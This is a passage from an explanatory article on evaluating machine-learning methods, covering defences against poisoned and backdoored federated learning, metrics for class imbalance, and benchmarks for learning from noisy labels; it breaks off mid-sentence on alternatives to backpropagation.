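*FLDetector* does include the control, a test without the defense. With plain averaging on MNIST, an attack lowered accuracy from 98.4% to 10.1%, which is no better than guessing. With the detector, accuracy was 98.3%. MNIST was a good test here because the undefended model failed completely. Trimmed Mean without the detector gave only partial protection, and accuracy fell from 97.6% to 63.9%. That loss is much larger than the one Khan and colleagues measured with FedAvg, but 28% of the participants were dishonest here, compared with 20% in their test.

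The control leads to the opposite conclusion for another attack in the same paper, in which the attackers tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for wrong answers. With Trimmed Mean, the detector had practically nothing left to prevent, because the trigger worked on only 0.6% of test images without the detector, compared with 0.5% with it.

The control also has to measure the damage the attackers intend. When the server used plain averaging, this attack's backdoor trigger worked more than 99% of the time with or without the detector, because plain averaging lets even one undetected attacker plant a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy stayed at about 98% in both cases, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the damage.

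Another useful control is a cruder version of the method. *FLDetector* tested one that judged participants only by the size of their updates. Against the same backdoor attack, with a server that took the median of the updates, both versions caught every dishonest participant on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On FEMNIST, the crude version missed 29% of them, while the full method missed none. Because of this ceiling effect, a researcher who used only MNIST and CIFAR-10 would have seen no benefit from the more elaborate method. But easy data does not always hide the difference. Against another attack on MNIST, the full method caught every dishonest participant and the crude version caught none.

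A fair control for FedRecover is retraining from scratch with the same number of rounds of real updates. Khan and colleagues found that, with FedAvg, both FedRecover and retraining without it fully restored accuracy on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In another comparison, apparently on FEMNIST, ordinary retraining reached about 80% accuracy after 40 rounds, while FedRecover reached about 76% with the same number of real rounds. FedRecover also requires the server to store old updates, which took up about 200 gigabytes in one MNIST experiment.

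*FedRecover* reported that the estimated updates were necessary, but their benefit on MNIST evidently depended on slow training. In its experiments, each participant normally processed only one small batch per round, so a few rounds of real updates would have achieved much less than they do with FedAvg.

Even a dataset made for federated learning, such as FEMNIST, can be too easy a test. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) studied systems in which the server picks a few devices in each round from a very large pool. Without any defence, accuracy on FEMNIST was 82.3%. It fell by only about 2 points when 0.01% of the devices sent corrupted updates, and by about 5 points when 0.1% trained on corrupted data. In many rounds, the server picked no dishonest devices.

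Khan and colleagues found something similar with posts from more than 300,000 users of the programming site Stack Overflow. With plain averaging, the attack did serious damage when 20% of the users were dishonest, but none when fewer than 2% were. To reach 20%, an attacker would need to control roughly 60,000 devices, which Khan and colleagues consider impractical. At the lower rates, a defence could recover at most about 5 points on FEMNIST and nothing on the Stack Overflow data, so even a defence that did nothing would appear to work.

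## What changes when some classes are rare?

Accuracy gives every test image the same weight. CIFAR-10 has exactly 1,000 test images in each of its 10 classes, so accuracy also weights the classes equally, and a program that always answered "cat" would score only 10%. The same is roughly true of MNIST, whose classes are nearly equal in size. Many practical datasets have *class imbalance*, which means that some classes are much rarer than others. On such a dataset, a program can get every example of a rare class wrong and still have very high accuracy.

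### Measures for rare classes

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. A program that calls everybody healthy is right 9,900 times, so its accuracy is 99%. A second program finds 80 of the 100 patients and raises a false alarm for 5% of the healthy people (495). It is right about 80 patients and 9,405 healthy people, so its accuracy is 94.85%. The first program's accuracy is more than four points higher, even though it finds none of the patients.

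Other measures separate the two kinds of mistake. Let $TP$ be the number of patients found, $FN$ the number missed, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $TN$ the number of healthy people correctly cleared. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Recall is the share of patients that the program finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the equivalent figure for healthy people. With ten classes, it is the average of ten recalls, which on CIFAR-10 equals plain accuracy.

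| Program | Accuracy | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "healthy" | 99% | 0% | 50% | No alarms |
| Finds 80 patients, 5% false alarms | 94.85% | 80% | 87.5% | 13.9% |

Balanced accuracy ranks the programs correctly, but it doesn't show that about six in seven of the second program's alarms are false. That may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a cheap second blood test, but not if it leads to surgery.

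Precision also depends on how common the disease is. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the share of people who are ill,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With $r = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, precision is 13.9% when 1% of people are ill but 94% when half are. The same program can therefore look excellent on a test set with as many ill people as healthy ones. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, warn that researchers often keep all their rare examples and discard most of the common ones. This is reasonable for training but inflates precision if they do it to the test set. They suggest recalculating precision for the real share of rare cases. This works as long as the ill and healthy people in the test set resemble those in the clinic.

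Many researchers prefer a measure that doesn't depend on how rare a class is. A classifier usually gives each case a score and raises an alarm when the score passes some threshold. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the ROC AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. But most of that area can come from thresholds that nobody would choose. Brabec and Machlica give the example of detecting network intrusions, where a usable system can raise false alarms on at most 0.01% of harmless traffic, while the ROC AUC also covers the other 99.99% of the range of false-alarm rates.

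### How often researchers still use accuracy

Specialists have long known about these problems, yet accuracy remains common in their papers. The figure usually cited comes from *Learning from class imbalanced data*, a 2017 survey of 517 papers on rare events and imbalanced data from the preceding decade. Brabec and Machlica report that 201 of the 517 (39%) used accuracy as a measure. Some of the 201 may also have reported better measures, so their conclusions were not necessarily misleading. But these researchers all knew that their data was imbalanced, and people who haven't noticed the imbalance are presumably more likely to rely on accuracy. Brabec and Machlica also came across several papers whose proposed method had a lower accuracy than always predicting the common class.

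When one class is rare, a classifier can easily have high accuracy and still do no better than always guessing the more common class. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), a review of a popular remedy for imbalance, gives an example from a collection of mammograms. A decision tree was right about 97% of the time, but giving every case the more common label would have scored 97.68%. Only 13 of the 71 experimental studies in the review (18%) reported accuracy or its complement, the error rate. That share is hard to compare with others, because the 71 are mostly influential papers about one family of methods.

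### Making MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet imbalanced

Researchers can use the standard datasets to study imbalance by removing training images from some classes. Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2018), in *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, did this with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In their main design, they kept all the images in some classes and cut the other classes to a single smaller size. They varied the number of rare classes and the ratio between large and small classes, which went up to 5,000 to 1 on MNIST and 50 to 1 on CIFAR-10. The test sets stayed balanced, and the main measure was ROC AUC, calculated for each class against all the others and then averaged.

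They compared doing nothing with seven remedies. Oversampling repeats images from the rare classes until all classes are the same size, and undersampling discards images from the common classes. Two more train the network on data balanced in one of these ways and then adjust its last layers on the original, imbalanced data. The other three correct the network's outputs after training, one on its own, one combined with oversampling and one combined with undersampling.

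The correction divides the network's output for each class by that class's share of the training data. Suppose a training set has ten times as many cats as trucks, and the network gives an image a probability of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "truck". Dividing the first by 10 and the second by 1 gives 0.07 and 0.2, so the answer becomes "truck". The correction raised accuracy in the experiments, particularly when combined with oversampling, but it doesn't make the network any better at telling cats from trucks.

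On MNIST and CIFAR-10, oversampling was the best remedy in almost every case and never did noticeable harm. Undersampling was often worse than doing nothing. Buda and colleagues saw no sign that repeating the same few images led networks to memorise them, which had been of some concern.

Imbalance did more damage on the harder dataset. To get a similar drop in performance, MNIST needed a ratio about 100 times as extreme as CIFAR-10 did. By that rule, cutting some CIFAR-10 classes from 5,000 images to 100 would do roughly as much harm as cutting the same number of MNIST classes to a single image each. Someone who tested only on MNIST could reasonably, and wrongly, conclude that imbalance hardly matters. (Buda and colleagues used a different network for each dataset, so the images may not account for the whole difference.)

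Having fewer images does not fully explain the harm. Buda and colleagues also tested class sizes that fell in equal steps from the largest to the smallest. This leaves as many images in total as making half of the classes rare with the same ratio between largest and smallest, but performance fell much less.

The results on ImageNet were less favourable to oversampling. The table gives the average ROC AUC in percent.

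| Rare classes out of 1,000 | Ratio | No remedy | Oversampling | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 to 1 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| 800 | 50 to 1 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 95.0 |
| 900 (mean of three runs) | 100 to 1 | 90.4 | 88.3 | 85.4 |

Oversampling made no difference in the mildest case and did slightly worse than no remedy in the other two. At the ratio of 100 to 1, the three runs with oversampling were within about 0.2 points of each other, and all three scored below every run without a remedy, so chance doesn't explain that result well. Buda and colleagues urge caution because repeated runs sometimes differed by more than four points, but those runs used undersampling. A better reason for caution is that the most imbalanced training set kept only about a tenth of the images, and the training settings had been chosen for the full set. Each network took five days to train, so Buda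 and colleagues trained only 15, compared with 22,500 for MNIST.

A weakness specific to the CIFAR-10 results is that, for each remedy, Buda and colleagues trained eight networks and kept the one with the best score on the test set. Because they treated every remedy this way, the effect on the ranking is limited. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly showed that imbalance does harm and that oversampling beats undersampling, but they were a poor guide to how much harm to expect, and perhaps also to whether oversampling is worth doing on a large, varied dataset.

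### Long-tailed CIFAR and naturally rare classes

Most recent work on imbalance in images uses "long-tailed" versions of the standard datasets, in which a few classes are common and the others get steadily rarer. *PI-H2T* (2025) gives the usual recipe for CIFAR:

$$n_i = N \lambda^i$$

Here $N$ is the original number of training images per class, $n_i$ is the number that class $i$ keeps, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Researchers choose $\lambda$ to get a particular *imbalance factor*, the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. Common imbalance factors are 10, 50 and 100.

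For CIFAR-10 and a factor of 100, $\lambda$ is about 0.6. If numbering starts at 0, the ten classes keep about 5,000, 3,000, 1,800, 1,080, 650, 390, 230, 140, 80 and 50 images. The total is about 12,400 images, a quarter of the original training set. If the classes stay in their usual alphabetical order, airplanes are the most common and trucks the rarest.

The recipe changes only the training images. *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation?* (2026) notes that the evaluation images stay balanced, so plain accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR again equals average recall and is a sensible measure. But it leaves out the problem of false alarms. A network that labels 1% of airplanes as trucks loses very little accuracy on a test set with equal classes. If airplanes were 100 times as common as trucks, as they are in training, there would be about as many of these mistakes as real trucks.

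Long-tailed CIFAR also leaves out the reasons things are rare. Its 50 truck images are a sample from 5,000 ordinary ones, so they should be about as clear and varied as the airplane images. In iNaturalist 2018, nobody removed images to create the imbalance. The collection contains photographs of 8,142 kinds of animals and plants. *Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes them as community observations that reflect how often species naturally occur. Each class has between two and 1,000 images, according to *Mixture of Balanced Information Bottlenecks for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2025).

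Many of the species look very much alike, while a truck has little in common with a frog. A species with two photographs may also be one that is hard to photograph, or both pictures may come from the same person on the same day. Long-tailed CIFAR has no equivalent of this. (The frequencies in iNaturalist must also depend on where people go and what they like to photograph, so they are natural only up to a point.)

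Even iNaturalist doesn't test networks at natural frequencies. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) lists 437,513 training images and 24,426 validation images, the latter exactly three times the number of classes. An equal split of three images per species is suitable for comparing average recall, but it doesn't measure how many of a network's reported sightings of a rare orchid would be right.

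Artificial imbalance is still useful because researchers can control it. They can keep the same images and change only the ratio, or make a different set of classes rare each time, as Buda and colleagues did on MNIST. With iNaturalist, it is hard to tell whether a network fails on a species because the training set has few images of it or because the species is difficult to recognise.

### An imbalanced industrial collection

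De Silva and colleagues, whose literature review supplied some of the dataset counts above, also ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and an industrial collection of about 20,000 images in 100 classes of unequal size. The industrial collection came from March Networks, the company that funded the work. The experiment compared 48 augmentation methods as tests of image-search systems, rather than as aids to training. Such a system takes a picture and returns the most similar ones from a database. Altering a picture should not change its category, so any result from another category counted as a failure.

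De Silva and colleagues rank the alterations only on the three datasets combined, but their separate figures show that the order partly changed from one dataset to another. On every dataset, neural style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, was among the three most disruptive alterations, and KeepAugment, which leaves the most important parts of the picture intact, was the least disruptive. Shuffling small patches of the image caused the most failures on ImageNet and was in the top three on the industrial images, but came tenth or lower on CIFAR-10. Rotation ranked higher on CIFAR-10, where it came sixth, than on the industrial images, where it was in the bottom seven.

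Imbalance probably didn't cause the change in shuffling's effect, because ImageNet's classes were equal in size and shuffling was even more disruptive there. Image size is a more likely cause. The patch size was set to 8, presumably in pixels, which cuts a CIFAR-10 image into only 16 pieces but a 224-pixel image into 784, so each piece contains much less of any object. The industrial pictures also differ from CIFAR-10 in realism and clutter, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of unequal classes. It does show that CIFAR-10 alone would have been a good guide to the top and bottom of the ranking, but not to some of the alterations in between.

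### The winner depends on the measure

Larger comparisons of remedies for imbalance mostly use tables of numbers rather than images. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with doing nothing on 106 datasets, using six learning methods on each. SMOTE creates artificial examples of a rare class by picking points between a real example and one of its close neighbours. Three further measures matter here: F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall; G-mean, the square root of recall times the share of negatives correctly identified; and PR-AUC, the area under a curve of precision against recall. The second screening program above has a G-mean of 87% but an F1 of only 24%, because its many false alarms lower its precision.

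| Measure | Comparisons in which SMOTE beat doing nothing |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

SMOTE can therefore look like a clear success or a slight failure, depending on which row a paper reports. Intharah and colleagues explain that a classifier trained on balanced data predicts the rare class more often. It finds more rare cases but also raises more false alarms, which on balance raises its G-mean. Its ability to rank rare cases above common ones hardly changes. Lowering the threshold for predicting the rare class has the same effect without artificial data. With random forests and gradient boosting, two strong learning methods, a tuned threshold beat SMOTE even on G-mean.

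Papers that propose new remedies are not much help in choosing one. Of the 69 in the review by Intharah and colleagues, 68 reported their own method as the best overall. Liu and Luo (2026), in *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, instead ran more than 40 existing methods on 57 datasets under the same conditions, and found no overall winner. On the 34 datasets with two classes, a method called SelfPacedEnsemble had the highest F1 but came eighth on G-mean. UnderBagging, which trains many classifiers on different undersampled versions of the data, had the highest G-mean but was not in the top ten on F1. (By the formula Liu and Luo give, their G-mean for two classes is the same thing as balanced accuracy.)

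The number of classes also mattered. With two classes, the best method raised F1 to 74%, from 61% for XGBoost, a strong standard program, run without any correction for imbalance. On the 23 datasets with more than two classes, the best method, SMOTE, raised F1 only from 74.6% to 75.8%. Liu and Luo did not test images, but if they behave similarly, a ten-class dataset such as long-tailed CIFAR-10 could make a remedy look almost pointless even if it would be valuable in a two-class task such as telling sick patients from healthy ones.

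## What changes when the labels contain real mistakes?

When researchers remove truck images from CIFAR-10 to make the class rare, the remaining images still have nearly perfect labels. Many practical datasets have both rare classes and wrong labels, which are called *label noise*. Wrong labels change what a network learns if they are in the training set and distort the measurement of its performance if they are in the test set. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 62 methods for handling label noise, reports estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong.

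Methods for training on mislabelled data are needed because a large network can memorise all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and then do badly on new images. Researchers usually test such a method by taking a clean dataset such as MNIST or CIFAR, corrupting the training labels by a rule, training on them and measuring accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

### Noise made by a rule

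The rule is a table of probabilities known as a *transition matrix*. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$T_{ij} = P(\tilde{y} = j \mid y = i)$$

where $y$ is the true class of an image and $\tilde{y}$ is the label it ends up with. Under *symmetric noise*, every wrong class is equally likely. If the noise rate is $\tau$ and there are $K$ classes, the true label survives with probability $1-\tau$ and each wrong one has probability $\tau/(K-1)$. *Asymmetric noise* favours particular mistakes, so that a dog becomes a cat more often than a fish. In the strictest version, pair noise, all the mistakes for a class go to one other class.

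With 40% symmetric noise, about 3,000 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images of cats keep the label "cat". The other 2,000 are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, with about 222 images (4.4%) each. The true label is still more than 13 times as common as any other, so a network that learns the most frequent label for images that look like cats will classify them correctly. With ten classes, the true label remains the most common until the noise rate reaches 90%. The main danger is that the network will memorise individual wrong labels if it trains for too long.

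Pair noise at the same rate is harder to learn from, because all 2,000 mislabelled cats might now be labelled "dog". But the correct label is still more common, with 3,000 cats, and the mislabelled cats are still chosen at random.

People don't make mistakes at random. Suppose 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 5,000 trucks are so blurred that they look like cars, and annotators label 80% of those as automobiles but get all the other trucks right. A transition matrix would show that only 16% of trucks are mislabeled, which looks mild. But among the blurred trucks, wrong labels outnumber right ones by four to one, so a network that learns the most frequent label will learn to classify them as automobiles. Software that takes labels from written text can make equally systematic mistakes, since it may misread the same phrase every time. Song and colleagues call this kind of noise instance-dependent, and note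 that most existing methods assume it doesn't occur.

### CIFAR relabelled by crowd workers

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR training images. To make CIFAR-10N, they had three workers label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, at three cents per ten images plus bonuses. They blocked workers who gave obviously mechanical answers but otherwise accepted mistakes. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image, choosing a broad group first and then one of the 100 classes.

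| Label set | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote of three workers | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker per image (three sets) | 17.2% to 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one ("Worst") | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% |

These figures show that the mistakes cluster. All three workers gave the official label for 59.8% of the CIFAR-10 images but were unanimous on 60.3%, so for about 240 images they must all have chosen the same wrong class. If they had made independent, symmetric mistakes at the same rate, that would have happened about three times. The majority vote would also have been wrong only about 6% of the time, rather than 9%. (For some of the 240, the official label may be the mistake.)

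Workers most often confused trucks with automobiles, and they mostly mistook animals for other animals. On CIFAR-100, they mistook about 20% of snakes and worms for each other. Some "mistakes" were reasonable answers. For example, pictures of a man holding a flatfish have the official label "flatfish", but workers often chose "man".

Wei and colleagues then made synthetic noise with the same transition matrix as the human labels. This is a good control because it has the same noise rate and the same confusions between classes, and differs only in which images of a class get the wrong labels. Networks trained without protection against noise reached 86.7% accuracy with the synthetic version of the Worst set and 77.7% with the human one, so the human mistakes were considerably more harmful. Networks also memorised the human mistakes more readily, which Wei and colleagues attributed to the mistakes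 falling on misleading images.

The ranking changed too. The table shows six of the 18 approaches (17 methods and plain training) with reported accuracy on both versions of the Worst set.

| Method | Synthetic noise | Rank | Human noise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 93.6% | 1 | 92.6% | 1 |
| ELR+ | 87.4% | 2 | 91.1% | 2 |
| GCE | 87.1% | 3 | 80.7% | 13 |
| Plain training | 86.7% | 8 | 77.7% | 17 |
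| Co-teaching | 85.7% | 14 | 83.8% | 4 |
| ELR | 81.9% | 18 | 83.6% | 6 |

Most of the methods ranked in the middle on synthetic noise scored within a point of each other, so their order means little, but the change in Co-teaching's position relative to plain training is too large to dismiss. Co-teaching trains two networks, each picking out the images with a low *loss* (a measure of how badly the output disagrees with the label) for the other to learn from. It was a point worse than plain training on synthetic noise but six points better on human noise. Synthetic noise can therefore make a useful method look useless, as well as the reverse.

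The Worst set deliberately selects mistakes, so no real team of annotators would produce it. But the pattern also appears in the labels from single workers. On the first of those sets, Co-teaching and plain training tied at 91% with synthetic noise, while Co-teaching led by five points with human noise.

DivideMix and ELR+ were the top two methods with both human and synthetic noise, so a researcher who only wanted the best method could have found it with synthetic noise. Both use two networks and blend training images together, which helps even without label noise. On clean CIFAR-10, both exceed 95% accuracy, compared with 93% for plain training. On CIFAR-100, the difference between human and synthetic noise was much smaller, about one point for plain training.

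Comparing scores across papers is risky even when the labels are identical. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports 61.8% accuracy for plain training on the Worst labels, nearly 16 points lower than Wei and colleagues found. The gap must come from differences in the network, the training schedule or when accuracy was measured, and it is larger than the benefit of most of the methods.

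### Wrong pictures from the web

Workers who relabel CIFAR have to choose one of its classes, but images collected from the web may fit none of a dataset's classes. An image search for "ladybird", for example, can return a toy, a logo or a children's book. Zhou, Ge and Wu (2021) criticise the standard corrupted CIFAR datasets for leaving out such images in *Friends and Foes in Learning from Noisy Labels*. Their example is Clothing1M, a million clothing pictures from the web, in which more than half of the "jacket" images show jeans, which are not one of its 14 classes. Real noise also tends to leave some classes with far fewer correct examples than others, while symmetric noise on CIFAR leaves every class with about the same number.

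Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, studied web noise at controlled rates. Three to five people judged whether each of 212,588 images from Google's image search matched its label, making about 800,000 judgements in total. The researchers then took two clean datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 classes of small photographs) and Stanford Cars (196 models of car), and replaced a chosen share of the training images with web images that had been wrongly given the same label. They did this at ten noise rates from 0% to 80%, and repeated it with symmetric noise for comparison.

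Web noise did less harm than symmetric noise. Averaged over the ten rates, a plain network trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet scored 64.9% with web noise and 58.3% with symmetric noise. On the car images, it scored 77.7% and 53.8%.

But the special methods also helped less with web noise. MentorMix, the researchers' own method, blends pairs of training images and favours those with a low loss. On Mini-ImageNet it added 12.6 points with symmetric noise and only 2.1 with web noise. On the cars, it led the next best method by 3.5 points with symmetric noise. With web noise it scored 83.6%, slightly below the 84.1% of a standard network with a well-chosen rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Stopping training early, before the network memorises the mistakes, also seemed less useful with web noise, because accuracy late in training fell much less than with symmetric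 noise.

Real mistakes were more harmful than synthetic ones in Wei and colleagues' study and less harmful in Jiang and colleagues', but the two studies made different comparisons. Wei and colleagues matched their synthetic noise to the human confusions, whereas Jiang and colleagues used symmetric noise, which puts unrelated images under a label. Jiang and colleagues suggest that networks tolerate web mistakes because the wrong images resemble the right ones. It probably also helps that many of the wrong images belong to none of the classes, so they don't teach the network to confuse one class with another. A result on one kind of real noise may therefore not hold on another.

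### Medical images

*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent test. Its benchmark, LNMBench, tests ten methods and plain training on seven medical datasets. The researchers added errors to the clean labels of four: PathMNIST (bowel tissue), DermaMNIST (skin lesions), BloodMNIST (blood cells) and OrganCMNIST (organs on CT scans). Of these four, only PathMNIST has classes of roughly similar size.

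The labels in the remaining three datasets contain real mistakes. DRTiD has 3,100 retinal photographs, which community health workers and then experts graded for diabetic eye disease. Kaggle DR+ is a much larger collection of the same type, which ophthalmologists helped relabel. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays. Software extracted its training labels from radiologists' reports, and eight radiologists labelled its test set.

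The researchers used symmetric noise and a synthetic noise that depends on the image. To create the image-dependent noise, they trained a network on clean labels and drew each wrong label from the probabilities it gave the other classes. An image that looks a little like another class is therefore likely to get that class's label. The table gives percentage accuracy averaged over the last few passes through the training data. The first two columns use this image-dependent noise, and the last three use real labels.

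| Method | PathMNIST, 50% noise | DermaMNIST, 20% noise | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 56.5 | 80.0 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 37.1 |
| SCE | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.0 | 65.9 | 40.5 |
| CDR | 59.1 | 82.0 | 50.8 | 67.9 | 38.0 |
| Co-teaching | 86.5 | 73.1 | 38.3 | 62.4 | 35.3 |
| DivideMix | 82.4 | 66.7 | 41.1 | 54.0 | 21.2 |

Co-teaching and DivideMix beat plain training by about 26 to 30 points on PathMNIST, but both do worse than plain training on all three datasets with real mistakes. SCE changes the loss so that wrong labels affect the network less, and CDR curbs updates to weights that seem to be fitting noise. Neither helps much on PathMNIST, but both beat plain training on all three of the others.

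Plain training looks even better when comparing each method's highest accuracy at any point in training. It beat all ten methods on both retinal datasets by that measure, and only SCE beat it on CheXpert. But in practice, nobody could pick that point without seeing the test results. Ma and colleagues also tried a more realistic rule, stopping where accuracy was highest on separate images with noisy labels. Plain training then came first on DRTiD and was within 0.4 points of the best on Kaggle DR+, but six methods beat it on CheXpert.

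Class imbalance explains part of the failure. Co-teaching treats a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, but images from a rare class also have a high loss because the network has seen too few of them to learn it. On DermaMNIST with 20% label noise, Co-teaching discarded all the correctly labelled images of two rare classes early in training and then recognised none of their test images. It kept nearly all the correctly labelled images of the most common class.

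To check this explanation, Ma and colleagues made PathMNIST imbalanced, with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest. On the original dataset with 20% noise, Co-teaching and DISC, a related method, had beaten plain training in every class. On the imbalanced version, they still had higher overall accuracy but did worse on the rare classes. Ma and colleagues also gave each class in DISC its own threshold for accepting a label and made two other adjustments. DISC's accuracy rose from 45% to 57% on DRTiD, from 54% to 68% on Kaggle DR+ and from 31% to 41% on CheXpert, beating plain training on all three. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the thresholds, but its size fits the explanation.

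DivideMix was also the best of the methods in the table above on human-labelled CIFAR-10, so real mistakes alone can't explain why it failed here. CIFAR-10N has 50,000 images in ten classes of equal size, whereas DRTiD has only 1,600 training images in classes of very unequal size. Ma and colleagues also kept the training settings that each method's inventors had recommended, many of which were presumably chosen on datasets such as CIFAR. Better settings might have made some of the methods work, although a hospital with few reliable labels would have trouble finding them.

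The benchmark's results at 90% noise, where every method collapsed, are of little use for judging the methods. PathMNIST has nine classes, so under the standard recipe for symmetric noise, 10% of the images in each class keep their true label and 11.25% get each of the eight wrong labels, which makes every wrong label more common than the true one.

Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise*, report somewhat more encouraging results from a related task, in which several hospitals jointly train a network to outline organs or tumours. They used six datasets with real disagreements, mostly between human annotators. Of the four methods they tested that were designed to protect against wrong labels, FedSelect did best overall. It learns which examples and participants to rely on. Ordinary FedAvg, which has no such protection,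 remained competitive.

### Finding the wrong labels

Some methods look for wrong labels so that people can correct or remove them. *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (Srikanth, Irvin and colleagues, 2023) introduces a detector called SEMD and compares it with four others on CIFAR. SEMD fits a simple classifier on top of a network already trained on a large image collection, then flags labels that the classifier's probabilities contradict. The table gives F1 scores for three of the five detectors on CIFAR-100.

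| Detector | Symmetric | Asymmetric | Most plausible wrong class | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMD | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| TracIn | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| CLIP, with no training on CIFAR | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

The noise rate differs between the columns, so only figures within a column are comparable. SEMD was first or second of the five on all three kinds of synthetic noise but last on human mistakes. The untrained detector was last on two of the synthetic kinds and first on human mistakes. It uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to identify what a picture shows. On CIFAR-10, SEMD also dropped on human mistakes, to fourth, but the CLIP detector came last, so the simpler method isn't always better on human mistakes.

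Srikanth and colleagues then used SEMD on CheXpert and on METER-ML, a collection of 86,599 aerial and satellite images of sites that may emit methane. Many of METER-ML's training labels come from public records with outdated or slightly wrong coordinates. They removed suspicious labels, retrained the classifier and measured ROC AUC against labels that experts had agreed on.

Removing labels helped mainly when there was little training data. With 5% of METER-ML, ROC AUC for landfills rose by about 6 points. With 5% of CheXpert, it rose by about 3 points for an enlarged heart and fell by about half a point for fluid in the lungs. With the full datasets, the changes were small and went in both directions. Larger datasets may make networks less sensitive to wrong labels, or the detector may have removed too many correct ones. The best results also relied on expert-labelled validation images,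 which many organisations lack, to decide how many labels to remove from each class.

Other detectors have transferred better. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, tested a range of them on image and tabular data, with both synthetic and real noise. No detector was best in every test, but one was consistently near the top. It averages the network's predicted probabilities over all of training and measures how far the given label's average falls below that of the most probable other label.

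### What synthetic noise can establish

The main advantage of synthetic noise is that researchers know exactly how much there is and which labels are wrong. They can raise the rate from 20% to 40% while keeping the images, the network and the test set the same, to measure how quickly a method's performance deteriorates. With Clothing1M, the rate is fixed, and researchers can only estimate it from a sample.

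When researchers know which labels are wrong, they can also check whether a method works for the reason its inventors give. VolMinNet, one of the methods in LNMBench, tries to estimate the transition matrix from noisy data. Because Ma and colleagues had created the noise, they could compare the estimate with the true matrix. They found that better estimates usually went with higher accuracy under symmetric noise. Above a noise rate of 50%, the estimates became much worse and accuracy fell. Creating the noise also let them count the correctly labeled images that Co-teaching discarded.

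Synthetic noise is less reliable for general claims about wrong labels. Jiang and colleagues point to two well-known studies from 2017 that used only slightly different noise. One found that networks generalise poorly from noisy labels, and the other found that they can withstand huge amounts of noise. Results on synthetic noise aren't a safe basis for ruling out a method either, as Co-teaching's results on CIFAR-10N show.

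Recent papers often test methods on both synthetic and real label noise. *GAMR* (2026) uses CIFAR with symmetric and asymmetric noise, along with several real noisy datasets. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* also uses the human labels of CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N and the web images of Clothing1M. The human-labelled CIFAR sets and Clothing1M don't test how methods handle medical labelling mistakes when the important classes are rare.

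Cost is a poor reason to leave human labeling mistakes out of tests on simple images. At the rates Wei and colleagues paid, the 150,000 labels for CIFAR-10N cost about $450 before bonuses, and anyone can now download them for free. Cost is a stronger reason with medical data, because experts must also provide the correct labels. Ma and colleagues say the shortage of real noisy datasets with reliable reference labels makes it harder to find out why the methods fail.

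## Do methods that win on standard datasets win elsewhere?

Rare classes and wrong labels can each change which method performs best. Experiments on these two problems mostly altered one property of the data at a time, but moving a method from CIFAR-10 to a new use changes several at once. The new data may be a million photographs in 1,000 classes, or pictures that a hospital or a farm took for its own purposes. Some well-known ideas still worked after such a move, and others failed almost completely.

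### Learning without backpropagation

Nearly all neural networks learn by *backpropagation*, which works out how much each weight contributed to a mistake. It starts with the error at the network's output and passes that error back layer by layer, through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Neuroscientists have long doubted that brains learn this way. Connections between neurons carry signals in only one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections to carry the error back, with exactly the same strengths as the first.

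Several algorithms avoid this requirement. For one layer of a network, the step back is

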